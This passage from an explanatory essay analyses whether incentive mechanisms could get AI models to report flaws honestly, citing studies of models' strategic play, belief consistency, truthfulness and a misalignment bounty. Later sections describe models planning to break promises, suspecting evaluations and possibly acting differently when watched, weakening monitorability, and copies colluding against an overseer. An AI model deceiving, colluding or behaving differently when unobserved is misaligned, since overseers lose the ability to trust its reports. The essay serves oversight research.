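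Larger models are more consistent, but they differ greatly from one another. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios based on risks from AI. Nearly a third were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each side does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In one scenario, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action best for the two sides together in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

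Each model's tendency was fairly steady. When Cobben and colleagues ran a sample of the scenarios five times, the standard deviation of these rates was at most 8 percentage points for the 13 models still available. But the overseer couldn't have predicted the tendency from the scenario's payoffs. A model that holds back 98% of the time is evidently not just maximising its own side's payoff, so a fine described in terms of payoffs might influence it less than the overseer expects.

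Some mechanisms also rely on what a claimant believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether models act on the beliefs they state. The researchers asked each model how likely a patient was to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, what the model would do about that patient. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether the patient has the disease, the model's decision should give no further information about that.

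Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. The model treats 50 of the patients. If 20 of the treated patients are ill but only 10 of the untreated patients are, the model's treatment choices used information about who was ill that its reported probabilities left out.

The model's decisions should also shift towards treatment as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that answers passing both tests could have come from somebody who really held the stated beliefs and pursued consistent goals, with some randomness. The tests require no assumption about what those goals are. In diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, the models' stated beliefs left out some of the information the models had, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

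More capable models therefore seem to come closer to having coherent beliefs and preferences. But the judge still needs to know what those preferences are, such as how many points a model would give up to have a flawed program scrapped, and a consistency test doesn't measure that.

### Rewards in training and promises in use

A fine can affect a model in two ways. During training, the fine is a low score, which makes the model less likely to repeat the answer that earned it, even if the model doesn't want anything. After training, the fine is only described in the model's instructions, so it works if the model cares about what it would lose and believes the overseer will impose the fine.

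The experiments that trained models on peer prediction scores used rewards in the first way, and they changed what the models said. There is much less evidence about promised rewards. In May 2025, researchers tested these directly with a tournament that offered models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals at odds with what people want from them. The organisers were most interested in evidence that a model was trying to deceive its developers. They asked each model five times and promised to divide the money according to how important and convincing the reports were. Each model could say how it wanted its share spent.

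Most models answered that they were not misaligned. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported once that users could prompt it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems in all five attempts, including that it made up facts and could write propaganda. It also described its wish for the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. The organisers accepted all six reports as valid but fairly minor and divided the money equally among them.

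The organisers then spent the money largely as the models had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a donation to alignment research, and in three of its five answers it named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The organisers donated to it in cryptocurrency, which left a public record that other models could check. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose tests of its own biases, so the organisers ran a standard test of stereotypes. The model scored 68, where 50 means no bias.

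The tournament paid for confessions but not for truthful denials, so a model that wanted the money should have confessed whether or not the confession was true. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out that it could invent a misalignment to collect the reward. Yet most models turned the money down, which suggests that they cared little about it or cared more about answering accurately.

The trial runs also suggest that the money mattered little. The organisers told the models in those runs that there would be no reward but asked them to act as if there were, and the answers were similar. But the sums were tiny, and a reward that a model valued more might have had more effect. The tournament does not show whether more capable models care more about promised rewards.

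Models do respond to other changes in the stated rules. Cobben and colleagues added features such as a mediator to their scenarios, which raised the rate of socially beneficial choices by up to 31%.

### Working out the best move

A claimant in Moore and Repullo's mechanism has to reason backwards from the final choice. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models in a game where similar reasoning matters. In each round, one player can give up some of its own payoff to increase another's by a larger amount. The same two players never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish player won't give in that round. Giving in the round before therefore can't be rewarded, so a selfish player won't give then either, and so on back to the first round.

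When a game has no known last round, players may benefit from giving if others will hear about it. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, followed these incentives fairly closely, giving when a good reputation would earn them more later and otherwise keeping their money. Chat models, which answer more directly, often gave too much. In a game where nobody could spread a player's reputation, a selfish player would never give, but GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time. Two other chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick, never gave in that game.

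All these models were instructed to pursue their own long-term interest. The results therefore show how well a model can serve a goal it is given, but are weaker evidence of what it would pursue without such instructions.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether models report truthfully when the rules make truth-telling the best strategy. In each trial, five copies of a model ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a mechanism assigned one place to each copy. The models were GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every participant knew everyone's true preferences, which makes any profitable lie as easy to find as possible.

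Under *random serial dictatorship*, applicants take turns in random order, and each gets the available place it ranked highest. A false ranking can only hurt the applicant who submits it. Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply in the order of their lists, and each place is provisionally held for the highest-priority applicant so far. Applying to a first choice doesn't reduce an applicant's chance of getting its second, so ranking truthfully is again the best strategy. An efficiency-adjusted version gives applicants better places by ignoring some of the priorities that block an improvement, but applicants can sometimes benefit from a false ranking.

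| Mechanism | Is truth always best? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. For the last two rows, Hoshino and colleagues used the same instructions as the experiment with people and compared matching sets of preferences. The comparison in the top row is looser. The models were more truthful than people under all three mechanisms. They were most truthful where theory predicts they should be, whereas people were more truthful under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance than under the ordinary version.

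The models don't simply tell the truth out of habit. Hoshino and colleagues also tested them under the *Boston mechanism*, which makes every acceptance final immediately, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already full. The models often submitted false rankings under this mechanism, and those that did often got a better place. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, their false rankings often left them worse off.

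Part of this success may come from memory, since economists have written a great deal about deferred acceptance. Some models named the mechanism and recalled its best strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. A newly invented mechanism would be a harder test, because a model would have to work out the best strategy itself. Models can also be less truthful under a well-known mechanism if it is complicated. Truth is also the best strategy under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities, but Gemini was typically truthful only 70 to 90% of the time.

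Averaged over all the mechanisms, models were also about four percentage points less truthful when the game's story presented the places as jobs rather than schools, though the rules were identical. An overseer who tests a mechanism with one kind of dispute can't be sure it will work equally well with another.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in a sealed-bid auction where honest bidding is the best strategy. Over 30 trials, one model always bid its exact valuation. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close to its valuation and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

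Small errors of this kind would do little harm in Mihara's auction, where the owner only needs to outbid the impostor. But in Glazer and Ma's game, an owner who moves first loses her painting if she bids slightly too little.

Overall, more capable models seem to come closer to the reasoning the theory requires. This helps an honest claimant trust the mechanism, but it also helps a dishonest one find any mistakes in the rules.

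### Honesty against interest

If models had even a slight preference for honesty, an overseer could use the mechanism in which one claimant decides and the other acts as a witness. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) measured how much models reveal when their interests differ from the user's. In the test, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to the user, who then chooses a number. The user wants to match the true number, but the adviser wants the user to choose a number that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Economists call the message *cheap talk* because the adviser gives up nothing to send it and the user can't verify it.

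Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a selfish adviser with such a bias can't be both precise and credible. If the bias is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The user chooses the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 would like the user to choose 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints. The adviser prefers the first message at any lower number and the second at any higher number, so the adviser never gains by sending the wrong one.

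Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran this game with eight models and collected 39,569 responses. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the models did. The last two columns show what share of the uncertainty about the true number the messages removed. These columns exclude one model whose responses often didn't follow the required format.

| Bias | Messages in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from models |
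|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models revealed far more than a selfish adviser would in theory, usually by stating the true number plus their bias. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would typically answer 0.62. A user who has learned this pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover the true number. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made hardly any difference.

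This is hardly honesty against interest, because a user who took the answer of 0.62 at face value would choose exactly what the adviser wanted. Openness also gave the adviser a smaller loss in this experiment, because the "user" was a statistical program that had learned to interpret each model's messages. The loss is the square of the distance between the user's choice and the adviser's target. With a bias of 0.12, an adviser who reveals the truth loses 0.12², or about 0.014. One who uses the two equilibrium messages loses about 0.050 on average, because the user's choices are less accurate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do if vagueness served them better.

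The habit of exaggerating would also be much harder to correct in a dispute with two possible answers, because an overseer who can subtract 0.12 from a number has no similar way to adjust the answer "safe". The program also learned to interpret the models' reports from cases in which it knew the true number, and a judge in Solomon's position has no such cases.

More capable models were better at being strategically vague when they were told how many ranges the equilibrium had. In tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, reasoning models given this number named a correct range in 20 to 99% of their answers, depending on the model and the bias, while other models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the standard formula. When the instructions gave more ranges than any equilibrium could have, only Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range with any regularity, in 9 to 35% of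 its answers.

Models also break promises. In *The Structure of Deception* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, Shi studied games in which models announce what they will do before they act. In repeated games, most of the deception consisted of commitments the models already planned to break. When models could talk freely while gathering scarce resources, planned deception meant keeping quiet about what they had found. Models that lied equally often could differ greatly in when and why they lied.

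Most mechanisms for Solomon's dispute require an answer to a specific question, so a model has less opportunity to stay silent. But these results give an overseer little reason to assume that a particular model prefers honesty by even a tenth of a point, or that a more capable model has a stronger preference for it.

### Common knowledge and honest mistakes

A mechanism can at best get a model to report what it believes, which may be wrong. The two women before Solomon both knew whose child it was, but two models that have read the same program may both be confident and wrong about it.

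In the mechanism with a witness, an honest mistake by model B affects model A just as a lie would. If B overlooks 10% of back doors, A still does better by admitting a flaw, but it is then fined 10% of the time for telling the truth. If B overlooks more than 25%, A does better by lying.

If both models overlook the same back door, both honestly report "safe". Neither pays a fine, and the overseer accepts a false answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

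The theorems about noise assume that claimants know how often they make mistakes and revise their beliefs sensibly. Models may not do this, which could help or hurt the overseer. In the worst equilibrium of the buyer and seller's contract, a challenge convinces the buyer that he misread the quality. A model that never doubted its own findings would not be persuaded this way, but the overseer would have to deal with a lot of misplaced confidence. Other models give way under pressure, as the one that Mytsyk and colleagues studied often did before they retrained it.

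Common knowledge also requires each model to know what the other wants. In the cheap-talk experiment, Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked models separately which number the adviser and the user would each prefer. Reasoning models answered both parts correctly 91% of the time, and the others 65%. This suggests that more capable models come closer to meeting the assumption, but only at its first level. It doesn't show whether a model can correctly judge what its rival believes about it, or whether two models know that they have both found the same flaw.

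### Whether a model believes the rules

A fine deters a claimant only if the claimant expects the judge to collect it. Solomon himself did not follow the rules he announced. AI developers often put models in invented situations to see what they will do, and a model that suspects its situation is invented may not take the stated rules seriously.

Suppose A has found the back door and is certain that B will report it. Lying gains A 10 points but risks a fine of 20. If A thinks the overseer is less than 50% likely to collect the fine, it does better by lying. If A instead thinks the dispute is a test, it may care about neither the points nor the fine, and give the answer it expects the testers to approve of.

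Models have shown very different levels of suspicion that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of 10 models for signs that the models had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. They found such signs in an average of 0.34% of samples, and in no more than 2% for any model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studied a newer model, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

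The two figures measure different things. A model can wonder whether it is in a test without acting differently. AISI's tests were also about alignment, while Cobben and colleagues asked for decisions in short stories. Still, the higher figure is more relevant to an overseer who wants to try a mechanism on one of the latest models. The model may tell the truth in the trial because it thinks somebody is checking, and the mechanism may then fail when nobody can check.

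Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way for an overseer to find out what the model thinks of the rules. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. The most capable models may therefore be moving further from meeting this assumption. A public record of promises kept, like the one the bounty tournament began, might help persuade a model that the rules are real, but only if the model believed the record.

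### Copies and collusion

Two claimants are most useful to a judge when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of back doors. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1% of back doors. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same instructions, they could both miss almost 10%. Models from different companies may fall somewhere in between, because developers train them on much of the same text, often by similar methods.

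Using different models therefore helps, but it makes the assumption of common knowledge harder to meet. Two copies of the same model may be unusually good at predicting each other's conclusions and responses to a challenge, which brings them closer to common knowledge than two unrelated models are likely to get. The same similarity makes their agreement less informative. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily independent.

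Copies may also find it easier to collude, since they could settle on the same strategy without communicating. But if one model benefits from the answer "safe" and the other from "flawed", a false answer adds nothing to their combined score. As in Mihara's analysis of bribes, they would gain from colluding only if the rules let them raise that total, for example by collecting money from the judge. Collusion is a greater danger if both models benefit from the same false answer, perhaps because both would lose if the overseer found a flaw they had introduced together.

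Experiments on cooperation suggest how models might behave in such a case. In the games that Lorè and colleagues studied, letting players exchange messages raised the share of rounds in which both cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points. It also raised each player's average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round, on a scale from 0 to 5. Researchers usually regard more cooperation as a good result, but it would not be good for a judge who needs one claimant to expose the other.

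The same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is named after a story in which the police separate two suspects and reward each for informing on the other, which is a way to get the truth from people who know it. A model that always cooperates would protect its partner. It is hard to say whether Claude 4.5 Opus would, because in many of the scenarios cooperating also protected the public, whereas two lying claimants who cooperated would harm it.

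Reasoning models may be less likely to protect one another out of habit. Zhu and colleagues found that they cooperate when they expect a later reward and stop when they don't. This suggests that an overseer should worry most about capable models that meet repeatedly with no foreseeable end. Pairing models at random and preventing them from learning about one another's past reports would remove much of their reason to return favours.

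Distrust might also limit collusion. If models plan to break their promises as often as Shi's results suggest, two claimants may struggle to trust each other to keep a secret deal. But an overseer can hardly count on this, because copies with the same goal might not need promises to collude.

### Learning to tell the truth

Claimants who can't work out an equilibrium might still learn to play one. It's doubtful that people would, because the impostors in Ponti's model and the buyers in Melbourne could keep making the same mistake without discovering it. Developers can put a model through many more disputes than any student would complete. Banerjee and colleagues designed a mechanism for claimants who learn by a simple rule called *regret matching*.

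After each round, a claimant that uses regret matching looks back at all the times it sent its latest message. It calculates how much more it would have earned on average by sending a different one. The larger this regret, the more likely the claimant is to switch in the next round. Over many rounds, play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

In the mechanism, each claimant reports everyone's preferences twice. The judge treats one report as a proposal and carries out the outcome that would be right if it were true. The judge uses the other report to check the proposals. If a claimant's stated preferences imply that it would gain by challenging a proposal, the rules make the challenge automatically. The claimant who made the proposal then pays a fine larger than anything it could have gained from the outcome.

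When the rule is Maskin monotonic, every proposal that leads to a wrong outcome gives some claimant a reason to challenge it. Small lotteries based on the stated preferences give each claimant a reason to report its own preferences correctly. Further fines stop claimants from making false proposals that only they would challenge. In every correlated equilibrium, the judge gets the right outcome and nobody pays. The mechanism does not need a contest to name the largest number. In simulated trades between a buyer and a seller who used regret matching, play converged to the outcome the judge wanted, even though neither trader knew the other's preferences.

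These traders were simple programs, and language models learn differently. Regret matching requires a learner to work out what its other messages would have earned. Many methods of training a language model score only the answers it gives, so a model trained this way can't learn that lying is penalized unless it sometimes lies and the mechanism catches it. The proof also works when one of the fines is arbitrarily small, but a learner that switches messages in proportion to its regret might take a very long time to respond to a tiny fine.

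If a developer trains a single model to play both claimants, every change to the model alters both players, whereas regret matching assumes that each learner adjusts on its own. Training might still lead to honest reports, but Banerjee and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also covers only monotonic rules. It could apply to a dispute over a painting between claimants who value it differently, or to models that would give up points to stop flawed software. It can't apply to two models whose only goal is to have their answers accepted, because that goal doesn't depend on the truth. More practice or a more capable model won't change that.
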